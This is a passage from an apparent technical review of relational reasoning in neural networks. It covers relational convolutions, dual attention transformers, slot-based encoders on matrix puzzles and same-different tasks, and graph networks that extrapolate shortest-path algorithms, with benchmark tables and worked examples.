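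A harder test used the card game SET. Each network received pictures of five cards and had to report whether any three of them formed a set. Only 1,080 of the 85,320 possible triplets are sets. Altabaa and Lafferty used 70% of the sets for training and kept 15% for the final test, so the test used familiar cards in new combinations. Relational convolutions reached 97.9% accuracy. The next best design, a graph network with attention, reached 67.5%, and CoRelNet and the transformer both reached 56.3%, even though the researchers had used 1,600 training runs to tune the competing designs.

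With only one comparison per pair, one of the SET network's ten runs reached 98.5% and the other nine stayed below 65%. A single score can therefore carry enough information for this task, but extra comparisons made learning more reliable. Asymmetric comparisons gave the network more freedom within each comparison, and it fitted the training hands but failed on new sets. Extra freedom of this kind had also made generalisation worse in the ablations on the four standard tasks.

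### Ordinary and relational attention side by side

Relational convolutions still withhold the object embeddings, so they cannot be used to determine, for example, whether a row both follows the pattern ABA and shows only animals. Kerg and colleagues suggested letting features and relations compete to influence the answer. Webb and colleagues also saw value in a bottleneck that lets through a controlled amount of non-relational information, partly because human reasoning also mixes the abstract with the concrete.

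The Dual Attention Transformer lets both through, because each layer has ordinary heads as well as relational ones. Altabaa and Lafferty (2024), in *Disentangling and Integrating Relational and Sensory Information in Transformer Architectures*, compute the output of a relational head as follows:

output for item i = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ (rᵢⱼ Wᵣ + sⱼ Wₛ)

Here wᵢⱼ is the usual attention weight, rᵢⱼ is a list of comparison scores for the two items, and sⱼ is a symbol for item j, as in the Abstractor. Wᵣ and Wₛ are learned matrices that convert the scores and the symbol into vectors of the same length. The layer joins the outputs of all the heads and passes them to an MLP, which can use features, relations or both.

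The Abstractor uses the attention weight as the relation, whereas the dual design uses one set of learned maps to select an item and another to compare it. In a sentence, for example, a head could select a word because it is nearby and then compare its meaning with that of the current word. Altabaa and Lafferty prove that relational attention can approximate any rule that selects one item and computes a continuous relation with it, provided one item is clearly the best choice.

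The dual design was tested on five of the Relational Games, with 250 to 2,500 training examples for four of them and 5,000 to 25,000 for row matching. It needed fewer examples than transformers of similar size, and the difference was largest on row matching. A version with only relational heads did marginally better than the dual design, and CoRelNet, which has a stricter bottleneck, also did slightly better. Access to features therefore made performance only slightly worse on these games. Symmetric comparisons again made learning faster.

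The mixed design also did better than standard transformers on tasks that are not purely relational. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, it scored 89.7% against 86.4%, with 6.0 million parameters against 7.1 million. On linear equations, a four-layer network of the mixed design got 73.1% of the characters in the answers right, compared with 53.2% for a four-layer standard transformer. The gap was much smaller on expanding polynomials (91.4% against 89.2%), and both designs differentiated functions almost perfectly.

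### How far the gains reach in language

Altabaa and Lafferty trained language models of three sizes on 10 billion tokens of educational web text. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens that would give the same uncertainty, so lower is better.

| Approximate parameters | Standard transformer | Dual attention | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 16.94 | 16.09 | 5.0% |
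| 750 million | 14.65 | 14.31 | 2.3% |
| 1.3 billion | 13.63 | 13.43 | 1.5% |

The dual models were slightly smaller than the standard ones and still predicted text better, but their advantage shrank as the models grew. Three sizes are too few to show whether the advantage would vanish in a model hundreds of times larger. The dual models also ran more slowly because they lacked the specialised software that makes standard attention fast.

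The September 2026 study by Brasoveanu and colleagues used BLiMP to test what the models had learned about language, which perplexity does not show. BLiMP pairs a grammatical sentence with a similar ungrammatical one and checks whether the model assigns the grammatical one a higher probability. After training on 10 million words, the best dual configuration did so 70.7% of the time and the best standard transformer 68.2%, averaged over three runs each. The gains were smaller on word meaning than on subject-verb agreement, quantifiers and "island" constructions, which restrict where a question word can come from. These last three showed the largest gains.

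The gain did not extend to every measure. Both designs scored about 52% on a test of which properties belong to which concepts, and standard transformers were slightly better at predicting how long people take to read each word.

In a separate series of models, accuracy on BLiMP peaked at 70.3% when six of the 12 heads were relational, and tended to fall with more. Each added relational head replaced an ordinary one, so the decline may reflect the loss of word features. On the Relational Games, however, a network with no ordinary heads did marginally better.

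The two teams got different results with the simpler heads taken from the Abstractor, which retrieve only symbols. In a small language experiment, Altabaa and Lafferty found no advantage over a standard transformer. Brasoveanu and colleagues found that the simpler heads did as well as the full version at 10 million words. Both results may hold, because the teams used different measures and settings. At 100 million words, the full version did better on six of seven benchmarks, but each version was run only once, and the full version failed to train properly in another setting.

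The grammar result has caveats, because the dual and standard models also differed in their starting weights, and most differed in the activation function inside their MLPs. The activation function probably explains little, because dual models with the older function still scored 69.4% to 70.0%. The sixth place in the 100-million-word contest is weaker evidence for relational attention, since that model had 304 million parameters, against 98 million for the official baseline, and used a different optimiser and an additional training objective.

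### Held-out objects with a softer bottleneck

Designers have softened the bottleneck in two ways, and the evidence on held-out objects differs between them. The first passes on more comparisons but still withholds the embeddings. Relational convolutions, which take this approach, kept the bottleneck's benefit in tests, scoring at least 87% on striped squares in all five games. As in CoRelNet, the diagonals of the relation matrices still carry some information about single objects, but the network evidently did not rely on it enough to spoil its results on new shapes.

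The other way is to pass the embeddings to the decoder as well. When Kerg and colleagues gave the decoder both embeddings and relation scores, accuracy on held-out characters fell. The Dual Attention Transformer might avoid this because it keeps the two kinds of information in separate heads, but the published tests do not show whether it does. Altabaa and Lafferty tested it on new arrangements of objects from the same collection as the training examples, and BLiMP does not test relations among unfamiliar objects. Altabaa and Lafferty also used only games with true-or-false answers, which excluded colour/shape, the game on which CoRelNet did worst.

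A direct test would train versions of the dual design with different shares of ordinary heads on pentominoes, then test them on hexominoes and striped squares. If accuracy on row matching fell as the share of ordinary heads rose, access to features would be harming generalisation. Adding colour/shape would show whether the relational heads can separate the two attributes without the ordinary heads.

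## Whether the advantage survives in images with many objects and rules

The ESBN and CoRelNet received each object as a separate image, so they did not have to find the objects, and most of their tests involved one rule at a time. In an ordinary picture, the objects appear together and several rules may hold at once. Two kinds of test address these difficulties: matrix puzzles modelled on intelligence tests, and same-different drawings in styles missing from training.

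### One matrix puzzle, step by step

A Raven-style matrix is a three-by-three grid of panels with the last panel missing. The solver chooses it from eight candidates, so guessing scores 12.5%. In this made-up example, each panel contains some shapes and some lines:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top row** | 1 shape; diagonal and vertical lines | 2 shapes; vertical and horizontal lines | 3 shapes; diagonal and horizontal lines |
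| **Middle row** | 3 shapes; vertical line | 4 shapes; horizontal line | 5 shapes; vertical and horizontal lines |
| **Bottom row** | 4 shapes; diagonal and vertical lines | 5 shapes; diagonal line | ? |

The number of shapes rises by one along each row, so the missing panel has six. The lines follow the rule "exclusive or" (XOR), so a line appears in the third panel if it appears in exactly one of the first two. The middle row also fits the simpler rule "copy every line from both panels" (OR), but the top row doesn't, because its vertical line is in both of the first two panels and not in the third. The answer is therefore six shapes and a vertical line.

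The solver also has to ignore whatever doesn't matter. The shade of the shapes, for instance, may vary at random.

### Eight ways to divide the puzzles

In *Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks*, Barrett, Hill and colleagues (2018) generated puzzles like this one by computer and called them Procedurally Generated Matrices (PGM). Each rule is a triple of a relation, an object type and an attribute. The example combines (progression, shape, number) with (XOR, line, type). Each puzzle uses one to four of the 29 workable triples.

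The Wild Relation Network (WReN) is a relation network that treats each whole panel as one object, and nothing in its design separates the objects inside a panel. It puts one candidate in the empty place, encodes each of the nine panels as a vector, and computes a score from the vectors. It does this for all eight candidates and picks the one with the highest score.

Barrett and colleagues divided the puzzles into training and test sets in eight ways, each with 1.2 million training puzzles. The table shows WReN's percentage accuracy on new puzzles of the kind it trained on, then on the test puzzles.

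| Split | What is new in the test | Familiar kind | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Only the particular puzzles | 63.0 | 62.6 |
| Interpolation | Sizes or shades that lie between those in training | 79.0 | 64.4 |
| Held-out attribute pairs | Two attributes that never had rules in the same puzzle | 46.7 | 27.2 |
| Held-out triple pairs | Two triples that never occurred together | 63.9 | 41.9 |
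| Held-out triples | A triple that never occurred | 63.4 | 19.0 |
| Held-out line type | Any rule about the type of line | 59.5 | 14.4 |
| Held-out shape colour | Any rule about the shade of shapes | 59.1 | 12.5 |
| Extrapolation | Sizes or shades from the upper half of the range, after training on the lower half | 69.3 | 17.2 |

The test puzzles vary in difficulty between splits, so the drop within each row is more informative than a comparison between rows. WReN generalised partly to new combinations of familiar rules, but performed close to chance when the rule was new or the values lay outside the training range.

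Comparing panels in pairs helped on the neutral split. A ResNet-50 reached 42.0% there, and a ResNet that scored each candidate separately, as WReN does, reached 48.0%. Scoring candidates separately therefore accounts for only part of WReN's lead.

Some of WReN's errors look perceptual. On puzzles with a single rule, it scored 80.1% when the rule concerned number and 26.4% when it concerned size. Barrett and colleagues suggest that WReN may fail at extrapolation for a similar reason, since the extrapolation puzzles use the same rules as the interpolation puzzles and only the sizes and shades are unfamiliar.

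An experiment in *Extrapolatable Relational Reasoning with Comparators in Low-Dimensional Manifolds* (2020) suggests that perception is not the full explanation. A network had to classify the second of two objects as smaller than, equal to or larger than the first. It was trained to do this on the lower part of the size range and tested on the upper part, but its encoder had already trained on images from the whole range. An MLP that received both embeddings scored 79.5%, while a module that reduced each embedding to a few numbers before comparing them scored 94.1%. Since the encoder had already trained on large objects, much of the MLP's error came from how it compared them. On PGM extrapolation, the same kind of module reached 25.9%, which is better than WReN but still poor.

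### Answer choices that reveal the answer

The answer choices in a multiple-choice puzzle can also reveal which one is correct. This was a serious flaw in RAVEN, a second computer-generated set of matrices, released in 2019. Its designers made each wrong candidate by changing one attribute of the right one. If the right answer is a large grey square, the wrong ones might include a small grey square, a large black square and a large grey circle. Most candidates are then large, most are grey and most are square, so a network can find the answer without looking at the other eight panels, by choosing the candidate with the most common value of each attribute.

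*Object-Centric Differentiable Logic Networks for Abstract Visual Reasoning* recounts Hu and colleagues' finding that a network given only the answer candidates came close to the best accuracy of the time on the original RAVEN. Their corrected version, I-RAVEN, creates eight candidates by varying three attributes between two values each. Every value appears in exactly four candidates, so counting values no longer helps. CoPINet, one of the strongest networks on the original set, fell from about 91% to about 46% on I-RAVEN. High scores on the original RAVEN are therefore not evidence of relational reasoning unless the network also does well on a corrected set.

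PGM has a milder version of the problem. A ResNet given only the candidates scored 22.4% on the neutral split, well above the 12.5% expected from guessing. On extrapolation it scored 14.1%, which makes WReN's 17.2% look even weaker. *Generating Correct Answers for Progressive Matrices Intelligence Tests* (2020) has the network draw the missing panel, so there is no list of candidates to exploit.

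### How slot attention separates objects

WReN has to squeeze everything in a panel into one vector. An object-centric encoder instead produces several vectors, called slots, ideally one for each object. The best-known version, slot attention, dates from 2020 and works as follows:

1. A convolutional network turns the image into a grid of vectors and adds a code for each location.
2. The encoder creates a fixed number of slots, often six or seven, with random starting values.
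3. It computes a query from each slot and a key from each location, and takes the inner product of every query with every key.
4. A softmax across the slots divides each location among them.
5. Each slot's new value depends on its old value and on a weighted average of the locations assigned to it.
6. Steps 3 to 5 are repeated, typically three times in all.

The fourth step applies the softmax across the slots, so they compete for each location. In ordinary attention, the softmax runs over the items being read, and several queries can all draw on the same item. If a location has scores of 2, 0 and 0 for three slots, the first slot gets about 79% of its attention weight and the others get about 11% each. Over repeated rounds, one slot tends to take over a whole object.

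Training requires no object labels. A decoder turns each slot into a partial image and a mask, and the masks determine how the partial images combine. The training error is the difference between the combined image and the original.

### Slots combined with a relational bottleneck

Slots come out in random order, which is a problem for CoRelNet because an entry in its relation matrix might compare the first and third objects in one puzzle and the second and fourth in the next. When Webb and colleagues gave slots to CoRelNet, it scored 50.5% on the same/different task with held-out characters, which is about chance.

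OCRA, the network from the ablations described earlier, solves this by separating each object's features from its location. It uses each slot's attention map twice, once to average the image features and once to average the location codes. The inner product compares only the features, and the transformer uses the locations to identify which two objects each score refers to. The Slot Abstractor, from 2024, also separates the two, but it uses the features for the queries and keys of an Abstractor and the locations as its symbols.

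The table gives percentage accuracy on the four standard tasks, with five characters used for training and the other 95 for testing. All the objects in a problem, or in one candidate solution, now appear in the same image, each shifted at random by up to five pixels. The slot encoder had already trained on 180,000 images of other characters.

| Network | Same/different | Match-to-sample | Distribution-of-three | Identity rules |
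|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no slots | 66.6 | 49.9 | 50.1 | 54.8 |
| Slots and relation network | 77.3 | 61.6 | 52.1 | 66.0 |
| Slots and transformer | 68.5 | 74.0 | 60.6 | 78.3 |
| OCRA | 88.0 | 85.3 | 86.4 | 92.8 |
| Slot Abstractor | 96.4 | 91.6 | 95.2 | 96.4 |

The bottleneck's advantage survives in images with many objects and rules. The Slot Abstractor scores 18 to 35 points higher than a transformer given the same kind of slots, and comes within a few points of the ESBN's score on separate images.

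The Slot Abstractor also did well with realistic three-dimensional objects. The training images showed small and medium rubber cubes in four colours, and the test images showed large metal spheres and cylinders in four other colours. The Slot Abstractor scored 96.3% on match-to-sample and 91.6% on identity rules, compared with 87.5% and 78.8% for slots with a transformer. OCRA scored higher than that transformer on match-to-sample (93.3%) but not on identity rules (77.1%).

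When the test images resemble the training images, most of the gap disappears. On the SVRT's sameness problems, with 1,000 training images per problem, the Slot Abstractor scored 91.9% and slots with a transformer scored 89.9%. On the spatial problems, the transformer was slightly better.

### Many objects and up to four rules

A PGM puzzle can contain 144 objects. OCRA would turn these into about 20,000 pairs, and its transformer would then compare every pair with every other, making over 400 million comparisons. OCRA did not fit on a GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, even with one puzzle at a time. The Slot Abstractor compares slots rather than pairs of slots, so it needs only about 20,000 comparisons per head in each layer.

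*Slot Abstractors* compares it with two earlier networks. STSN combines slots with a transformer but has no relational bottleneck. PredRNet, from 2023, has neither slots nor a relational bottleneck. The results are percentages from one trained network per split, and a dash means no result was reported.

| Split | STSN | PredRNet | Slot Abstractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 98.2 | 97.4 | 91.5 |
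| Interpolation | 78.5 | 70.5 | 91.6 |
| Held-out attribute pairs | – | 63.4 | 63.3 |
| Held-out triple pairs | – | 67.8 | 78.3 |
| Held-out triples | – | 23.4 | 20.4 |
| Held-out line type | – | 27.3 | 16.7 |
| Held-out shape colour | – | 13.1 | 14.3 |
| Extrapolation | 20.4 | 19.7 | 39.3 |

The bottleneck seems to lower accuracy somewhat on familiar puzzles and to help with new values and new pairs of rules. It does not help with rules that were missing from training. For example, a network that has learned progressions of size and XOR on shade cannot apply a progression to shade if that combination was held out of training.

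With only a fifth of the neutral training puzzles, the Slot Abstractor outperformed STSN on that split, scoring 71.3% against 53.4%. STSN's lead on familiar puzzles therefore depends on a very large training set.

For the extrapolation test, the Slot Abstractor's encoder trained on the neutral split, which covers the full range of sizes and shades, and only the relational part was restricted to the lower half. The score of 39.3% is therefore weaker evidence that the model can handle unfamiliar images, though it is more useful for locating the error.

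There is little evidence from photographs. On V-PROM, a set of matrix puzzles made from real images, the Slot Abstractor scored 67.7%, and the best earlier result, from a relation network, was 51.2%. The test puzzles came from the same distribution as the training puzzles, so these scores are little evidence of how well the models generalise to new objects.

### Same-different drawings in new styles

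Guillermo Puebla and Jeffrey Bowers, the most persistent critics of these results, object that held-out characters still look a lot like training characters. In 2023, they trained the ESBN on ordinary same-different drawings, and it stayed at chance even on new drawings in the training style. It could learn the task only when each object was centred in its own image.

An appendix to *Visual Reasoning in Object-Centric Deep Neural Networks* (Puebla and Bowers, 2024) tests whether the ESBN depends on where objects appear in their images. With centred objects, the ESBN learned the task quickly and generalised perfectly to every new style. With objects at random positions, it learned nothing, even though each object still had its own image. The appendix also tests the trained networks on an image of random noise paired with a copy. The networks classified the two as the same with near certainty,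 but changing a single pixel was enough to reverse the answer.

So the ESBN was comparing whole canvases for exact equality. It lacked a description of an object that stays the same when the object moves. Webb and colleagues had replied to earlier evidence of this kind that the ESBN assumes the objects have already been separated, but that reply doesn't cover this experiment, because the objects were separate.

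The main experiments tested six newer networks and a ResNet-50 on four tasks. These were the familiar same/different task, match-to-sample (picking which of two shapes matches a third), deciding whether two pairs show the same relation, and relational match-to-sample. All training used SVRT outlines, with 28,000 to 196,000 images depending on the task. The table shows average accuracy in per cent over 13 new drawing styles, where chance is 50%. GAMR moves its attention around the image, stores items from it in memory and compares them. The glimpse network looks at small regions in turn and redraws them.

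| Network | Match-to-sample | Same/different | Comparing two pairs | Relational match-to-sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 65.1 | 68.9 | 66.3 | 62.6 |
| Slots and relation network | 81.7 | 67.2 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| OCRA | 83.4 | 73.9 | 65.4 | 62.5 |
| Glimpse network | 86.4 | 75.9 | 60.7 | 55.5 |
| GAMR | 81.2 | 79.8 | 72.3 | 69.2 |
| Vision transformer with CLIP pretraining | 72.2 | 72.7 | 71.8 | 70.7 |

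Object-centric designs helped considerably on the easiest task and hardly at all on the two that require comparing relations. Some of the low scores on those two tasks reflect a failure to learn, since slots with a relation network stayed at chance even on familiar drawings, and the glimpse network reached only 75.8% and 63.4% on them. OCRA's bottleneck gave it no advantage over the ResNet on these two tasks.

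Puebla and Bowers also estimated which pixels influenced each answer. For OCRA, GAMR and the glimpse network, these pixels lay mostly on the objects, even in new styles, while for the ResNet they were spread over the whole canvas. Puebla and Bowers conclude that the object-centric networks find the objects but cannot abstract the relation from them.

That conclusion goes a little beyond the evidence. A map of influential pixels shows where a network gets its information, but not whether the resulting vector describes the object well. OCRA's slot encoder was trained only on SVRT outlines and then frozen, so it may have located a filled shape or an arrow correctly but described it poorly. In Webb and colleagues' successful tests, the encoder had been trained on 180,000 images of similar characters.

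People see a shape as an arrangement of parts, whereas slot attention mainly groups pixels by colour, texture and position. Puebla and Bowers suggest that this difference could explain the trouble with the styles described earlier, in which different objects have the same parts in different arrangements.

As in the earlier tests of ResNets, more varied training did not fix the problem. GAMR did better on the withheld styles than the ResNet and the CLIP transformer, but it still lost a lot of accuracy, especially on the tasks that compare relations.

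*Mind the GAP*, by Kolner, Ortner and colleagues (2024), keeps an existing relational module but changes how the network processes the image. The system measures how much each small patch differs from its neighbours, examines the patch that stands out most in detail, masks it, and moves on to the next. This usually leads it to corners and other distinctive parts. An Abstractor then compares the patches' contents and uses their locations as its symbols, so it can relate the arrangement of parts within an object. Kolner and colleagues report better generalisation than earlier models on tests that include the same 13 drawing styles. This suggests that a sizeable share of the earlier failures came from how the models represented objects.

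Puebla and Bowers call abstract visual reasoning an open challenge for deep networks. Their evidence comes from fairly small networks trained on one task at a time. General models have since nearly solved the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2.

### Look-up tables in place of attention

SLOT-DWN, a November 2026 design, replaces everything after the slot encoder with logic. *Object-Centric Differentiable Logic Networks for Abstract Visual Reasoning* presents it as a way to evaluate relations such as "equal" exactly, rather than approximate them with inner products.

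The network discards empty slots and sorts the rest from top to bottom and left to right. It then converts each number in a slot into five binary digits, one for each of five thresholds, so a slot of 64 numbers becomes 320 digits. With thresholds of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the value 2.5 becomes 11000 and 3.5 becomes 11100. Values that are close together therefore differ in few digits.

To compare two objects, the network takes the matching digit from each and looks up the pair in a small table. There are four possible pairs, so the table has four entries, and training sets each to 0 or 1. One possible result is a test of equality:

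| Digit from first object | Digit from second object | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each of the 320 digits has its own table, and the network uses the same tables for every pair of objects. Further layers of larger tables combine the results, and the candidate's score depends on the number of 1s in the final output. A table lookup has no ordinary gradient, so training estimates one from how the output would change if the digits in the address were different.

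A learned table does not have to test equality. One with outputs 0, 0, 1, 1 would copy the first object's digit, so features can get through this bottleneck as well. The wiring lets the network compare only matching features, but does not force it to compare them.

With five training characters, SLOT-DWN scored 98.6% on same/different, 88.5% on match-to-sample, 84.4% on distribution-of-three and 91.5% on identity rules. It beat OCRA on the first two tasks and scored slightly lower on the other two, with between a quarter and a half fewer parameters. The Slot Abstractor's published scores are higher on every task except same/different. SLOT-DWN's clearest advantage came with only two training characters, when it scored 85.3% on same/different, compared with 66.5% for OCRA.

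Its main weakness was handling several rules at once. In these matrices, each panel held one object, and one to three rules governed its shape, size, shade and rotation. The networks trained on 5,000 puzzles with simple geometric shapes. The table shows percentage accuracy on those shapes and then on new ones, such as stars and card suits.

| Rules | SLOT-DWN | OCRA | Slot Abstractor |
|---|---|---|---|
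| One | 94.4 → 83.8 | 98.3 → 87.5 | 99.5 → 92.3 |
| Two | 84.7 → 75.9 | 88.5 → 79.1 | 92.1 → 80.0 |
| Three | 80.3 → 70.4 | 84.8 → 76.9 | 88.3 → 78.3 |

Performance dropped by a similar amount for all three networks on new shapes, so exact logic did not make the rules transfer better. SLOT-DWN performed worse to begin with, and its designers suspect that comparing only matching digits makes it hard to combine rules about different attributes.

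It also depends heavily on sorting the objects in its input. Without this step, match-to-sample accuracy fell from 88.5% to 61.8%. Sorting works for grids but would be unreliable for overlapping or scattered objects. A trained network accepts only a fixed number of objects. The designers have not yet tested the method on PGM or RAVEN.

On these matrices, the reasoning stage needs about 400 times fewer arithmetic operations than the Slot Abstractor's. The total falls only slightly, though, because both networks use the same slot encoder, which accounts for about 98% of the Slot Abstractor's operations.

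### How much of the error comes from finding objects

The table shows the accuracy lost in ablations, in percentage points. The first figure in each cell is the loss when the designers replaced the slot encoder with one that does not separate objects, and the second is the loss when they removed the bottleneck or the relational layer. All the tests used 95 held-out characters.

| Network | Same/different | Match-to-sample | Distribution-of-three | Identity rules |
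|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot Abstractor | 7 / 16 | 42 / 33 | 6 / 51 | 10 / 36 |
| SLOT-DWN | – | 31 / 15 | 24 / 9 | – |

Both parts matter, and which matters more depends on the task and the design. The Slot Abstractor doesn't need slots on three of the four tasks, probably because a four-by-four grid of image regions separates a few well-spaced characters reasonably well. SLOT-DWN needs them more because its tables require each input to refer to the same object position every time.

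The Slot Abstractor's remaining errors have different sources in different tests. With simple characters, failures to find the objects account for at most a few points, because the model scores almost as high as the ESBN did with separate images.

In the PGM puzzles, most of the remaining error comes from relating the objects. The held-out triples contain no unfamiliar shapes, sizes or shades, and the Slot Abstractor scored 91.5% on the neutral split with an encoder of the same kind, but only 20.4% when the triple was new. The extrapolation result supports the same conclusion, since accuracy was still 39.3% even though the encoder had already seen the full range of values. Some of that loss could come from how the encoder represents large or dark objects, but the size-comparison experiment shows that a better comparison can recover much of it.

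It is harder to explain why the networks do worse on the new drawing styles. They mostly locate the objects, so the errors come either from how they describe the objects or from how they compare the descriptions. The results with glimpses favour the first explanation, but the weak scores on tasks that compare relations show that the second also contributes. Researchers could separate the two by giving the relational module a correct description of each shape, such as a list of its corners, and repeating the tests. If accuracy on the new styles rose to the level of the old ones, the gap would be due to the encoder, which normally produces the descriptions.

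## Whether graph networks extend to larger problems and longer chains

A test problem can contain familiar kinds of objects and relations but have more of them, use larger numbers or require a longer chain of reasoning. Graph networks can process such problems, but whether they answer correctly depends on what their shared functions learned from smaller problems.

### Matching a network to the steps of a solution

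An MLP can represent any function that a graph network can, yet it usually needs far more examples to learn a relational task. Xu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *What Can Neural Networks Reason About?*, explain the difference with the idea of algorithmic alignment. A network aligns with an algorithm if each of its learned parts can take over one step of the algorithm and each of those steps is easy to learn. The measure is

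M = number of learned parts × examples needed to learn the hardest step

and a lower M means better alignment.

Suppose a network has to sum the squared differences between all pairs of numbers in a set. A graph network only has to learn (x − y)², because its design already applies one function to every pair and sums the results. An MLP that receives all the numbers at once has to learn the whole calculation. With ten numbers, the theoretical bound on how many examples the MLP needs is on the order of a hundred times larger than the graph network's.

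The theorem assumes that the parts train one after another, each with correct answers for its own step. Ordinary training supplies correct answers only for the final step, but experiments showed the same tendency. In one task, the networks had to find the difference in value between the most and least valuable of several treasures. An MLP scored 9%, while Deep Sets, which applies one function to each object and sums the results, scored 96%. When the researchers first sorted the treasures by value, the MLP scored 100%, since it then only had to subtract one number from another. In a second task, the networks had to name the colours of the two treasures furthest apart. Deep Sets scored 21% on this relational question, while graph networks scored over 90%.

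All these test problems came from the training distribution, and a network that learns quickly on that distribution can still fail outside it. *Extrapolatable Relational Reasoning with Comparators in Low-Dimensional Manifolds* found that the number of examples a network needed to learn to judge familiar sizes did not predict its accuracy on larger ones.

### Why an MLP continues in a straight line

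To extrapolate, a learned part has to compute its step correctly on inputs outside the training data. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) studies how MLPs behave on such inputs, mainly MLPs with ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero. Each unit's output is a straight line with one bend. Far enough out in any direction, the input has passed every bend, and the remaining straight lines add up to a single straight line.

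For example, two ReLU units can compute

max(0, x) + 2 × max(0, x − 1)

This equals x² when x is 0, 1 or 2. But when x is 3 it gives 7 instead of 9, and when x is 10 it gives 28 instead of 100.

The output of every ReLU network eventually becomes linear as the input moves away from the origin in a fixed direction. Xu and colleagues prove that this happens quickly, with the deviation from a straight line shrinking at least as fast as 1/t, where t is the distance from the origin. Their proof covers infinitely wide two-layer networks trained in infinitely small steps. They also trained ordinary networks in more than 2,000 combinations of data and settings and measured each network's output along 5,000 random directions beyond its training data. In more than 96% of cases, a straight line fitted almost perfectly (R² above 0.99).

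An MLP can therefore extrapolate linear rules, such as adding two numbers, but few others. On linear rules, the networks extrapolated well when the training examples covered every direction from the origin, but often failed when one input was constant or always positive during training.

### A shortest path in three rounds

Finding the shortest route through a network of roads shows what this means for graph networks. Suppose there are five roads between the towns S, A, B and T, with these lengths:

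- S to A: 4
- S to B: 1
- A to B: 2
- A to T: 1
- B to T: 5

The Bellman–Ford algorithm finds the distance from S to every other town. In each round, it updates every town v from its neighbours u:

new distance of v = minimum over u of (old distance of u + length of the road from u to v)

Each town also counts as its own neighbour, at distance zero, so it keeps its old value if no route is shorter.

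| Round | S | A | B | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 | ∞ |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

In the third round, T can be reached through A, a distance of 3 + 1 = 4, or through B, a distance of 1 + 5 = 6. If a graph network combines messages by taking their minimum, its learned function only has to add a distance and a road length. Addition is linear, so an MLP that has learned it can still add correctly when roads are longer than those in its training data.

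A network that sums its messages gets 4 + 6 = 10 if it uses the same learned function. To recover the minimum, 4, it has to learn a more complicated function. For example, it could turn each value c into e^(−c), add the results and take the negative logarithm, which gives about 3.87. An MLP can approximate these curves over the range of its training data, but outside that range it continues them as straight lines.

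Xu and colleagues tested both designs by training on graphs of 20 to 40 nodes with edge weights between 1 and 5, then testing on graphs of 50 to 70 nodes with weights up to 10. The shortest paths had at most three steps. Networks that took minimums extrapolated much better than networks that summed, although the choice mattered less on graphs like those used in training. Errors were also higher when the training graphs had very few or very many edges.

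The built-in step can also go into the input. To predict how stars move under gravity, a network normally has to learn a non-linear function of their masses and distances. Xu and colleagues computed the non-linear part beforehand and attached it to the edges. This added no new information, but the network extrapolated better to unseen masses and distances.

Their proof for graph networks covers a simpler task, finding the largest number of neighbours that any node has. It applies only if the network takes a maximum at the end and the training graphs vary enough in their largest and smallest numbers of neighbours. Training only on rings, where every node has two neighbours, breaks the second condition.

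### Proofs that cover graphs of any size

Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths*, began with a five-parameter network that runs one round of Bellman–Ford. They proved that if the network's error is small on eight training graphs, each a path of one or two edges, then its error is proportionally small on every graph. The eight graphs cover all the ways the network's ReLU units can be on or off, so no other rule fits them.

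Larger networks have more freedom, so the main theorem needs a penalty on the number of non-zero weights. It has three conditions for learning K rounds of the algorithm:

- the network combines messages by taking the minimum and has at least K layers;
- the training set includes certain small graphs, nearly all of them paths;
- the training error plus the penalty is close to its lowest possible value.

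The network's distances after K rounds are then nearly correct on graphs of any size. The proof works because Bellman–Ford is the accurate solution with the fewest non-zero weights. A two-layer network with two-layer MLPs can run two rounds of it with 10 non-zero weights, and no network with fewer can fit the training graphs accurately.

Nerem and colleagues penalised the sum of the weights' absolute values because gradient descent cannot easily reduce the number of nonzero weights. They trained the network only on small graphs to compute two rounds, and also ran it three times in succession to compute six. The table shows its average relative error on larger graphs.

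| Rounds and training | 100 nodes | 500 nodes | 1,000 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two rounds, no penalty | 0.0202 | 0.0242 | 0.0183 |
| Two rounds, penalty | 0.0036 | 0.0036 | 0.0035 |
| Six rounds, no penalty | 0.0617 | 0.0881 | 0.0951 |
| Six rounds, penalty | 0.0022 | 0.0029 | 0.0041 |

Increasing the problem size alone caused little trouble even without the penalty, because the network already took minimums. Repetition caused more trouble, with errors growing three- to fivefold over six rounds without the penalty but staying below 0.005 with it.

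The guarantee covers any number of nodes but only K rounds. In the example with four towns, a perfect two-round network gives T a distance of 5, although the shortest route is 4. Handling paths with more steps requires running the network again.

*Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?* (Wittig, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2026) reduced the training set to K + 1 paths and used a penalty that gradient descent can handle directly. But this requires a network with exactly K layers and training graphs with edge weights that grow exponentially with K. The paper's broader theorem covers other algorithms, including minimum spanning trees and some forms of dynamic programming, which builds a solution from the solutions to smaller problems.

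They also prove that a standard graph network cannot learn some tasks, such as finding shortest paths when nothing in the input marks the starting node. In tests on graphs of 64 and 256 nodes, the standard network had errors of 0.84 to 0.99, whereas one that could identify the starting node had errors below 0.004.

Neither team proves that gradient descent will reach a low enough training error, though it did so in their experiments. Wittig and colleagues found that error was no higher on graphs of 1,024 nodes than on graphs of 64.

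### Larger graphs with different neighbourhoods

These guarantees depend on a close match between network and algorithm. *From Local Structures to Size Generalization in Graph Neural Networks* (Yehudai, Fetaya and colleagues, 2020) shows that without one, a network can learn a rule that fits its training graphs but fails on larger ones. Suppose every training graph has 10 nodes with 4 neighbours each, and the task is to count the edges. The correct rule is to add up every node's neighbours and halve the total, which gives 20. The rule "two edges per node" also gives 20. On a graph of 20 nodes with 8 neighbours each, the first rule gives the correct answer of 80, but the second gives 40.

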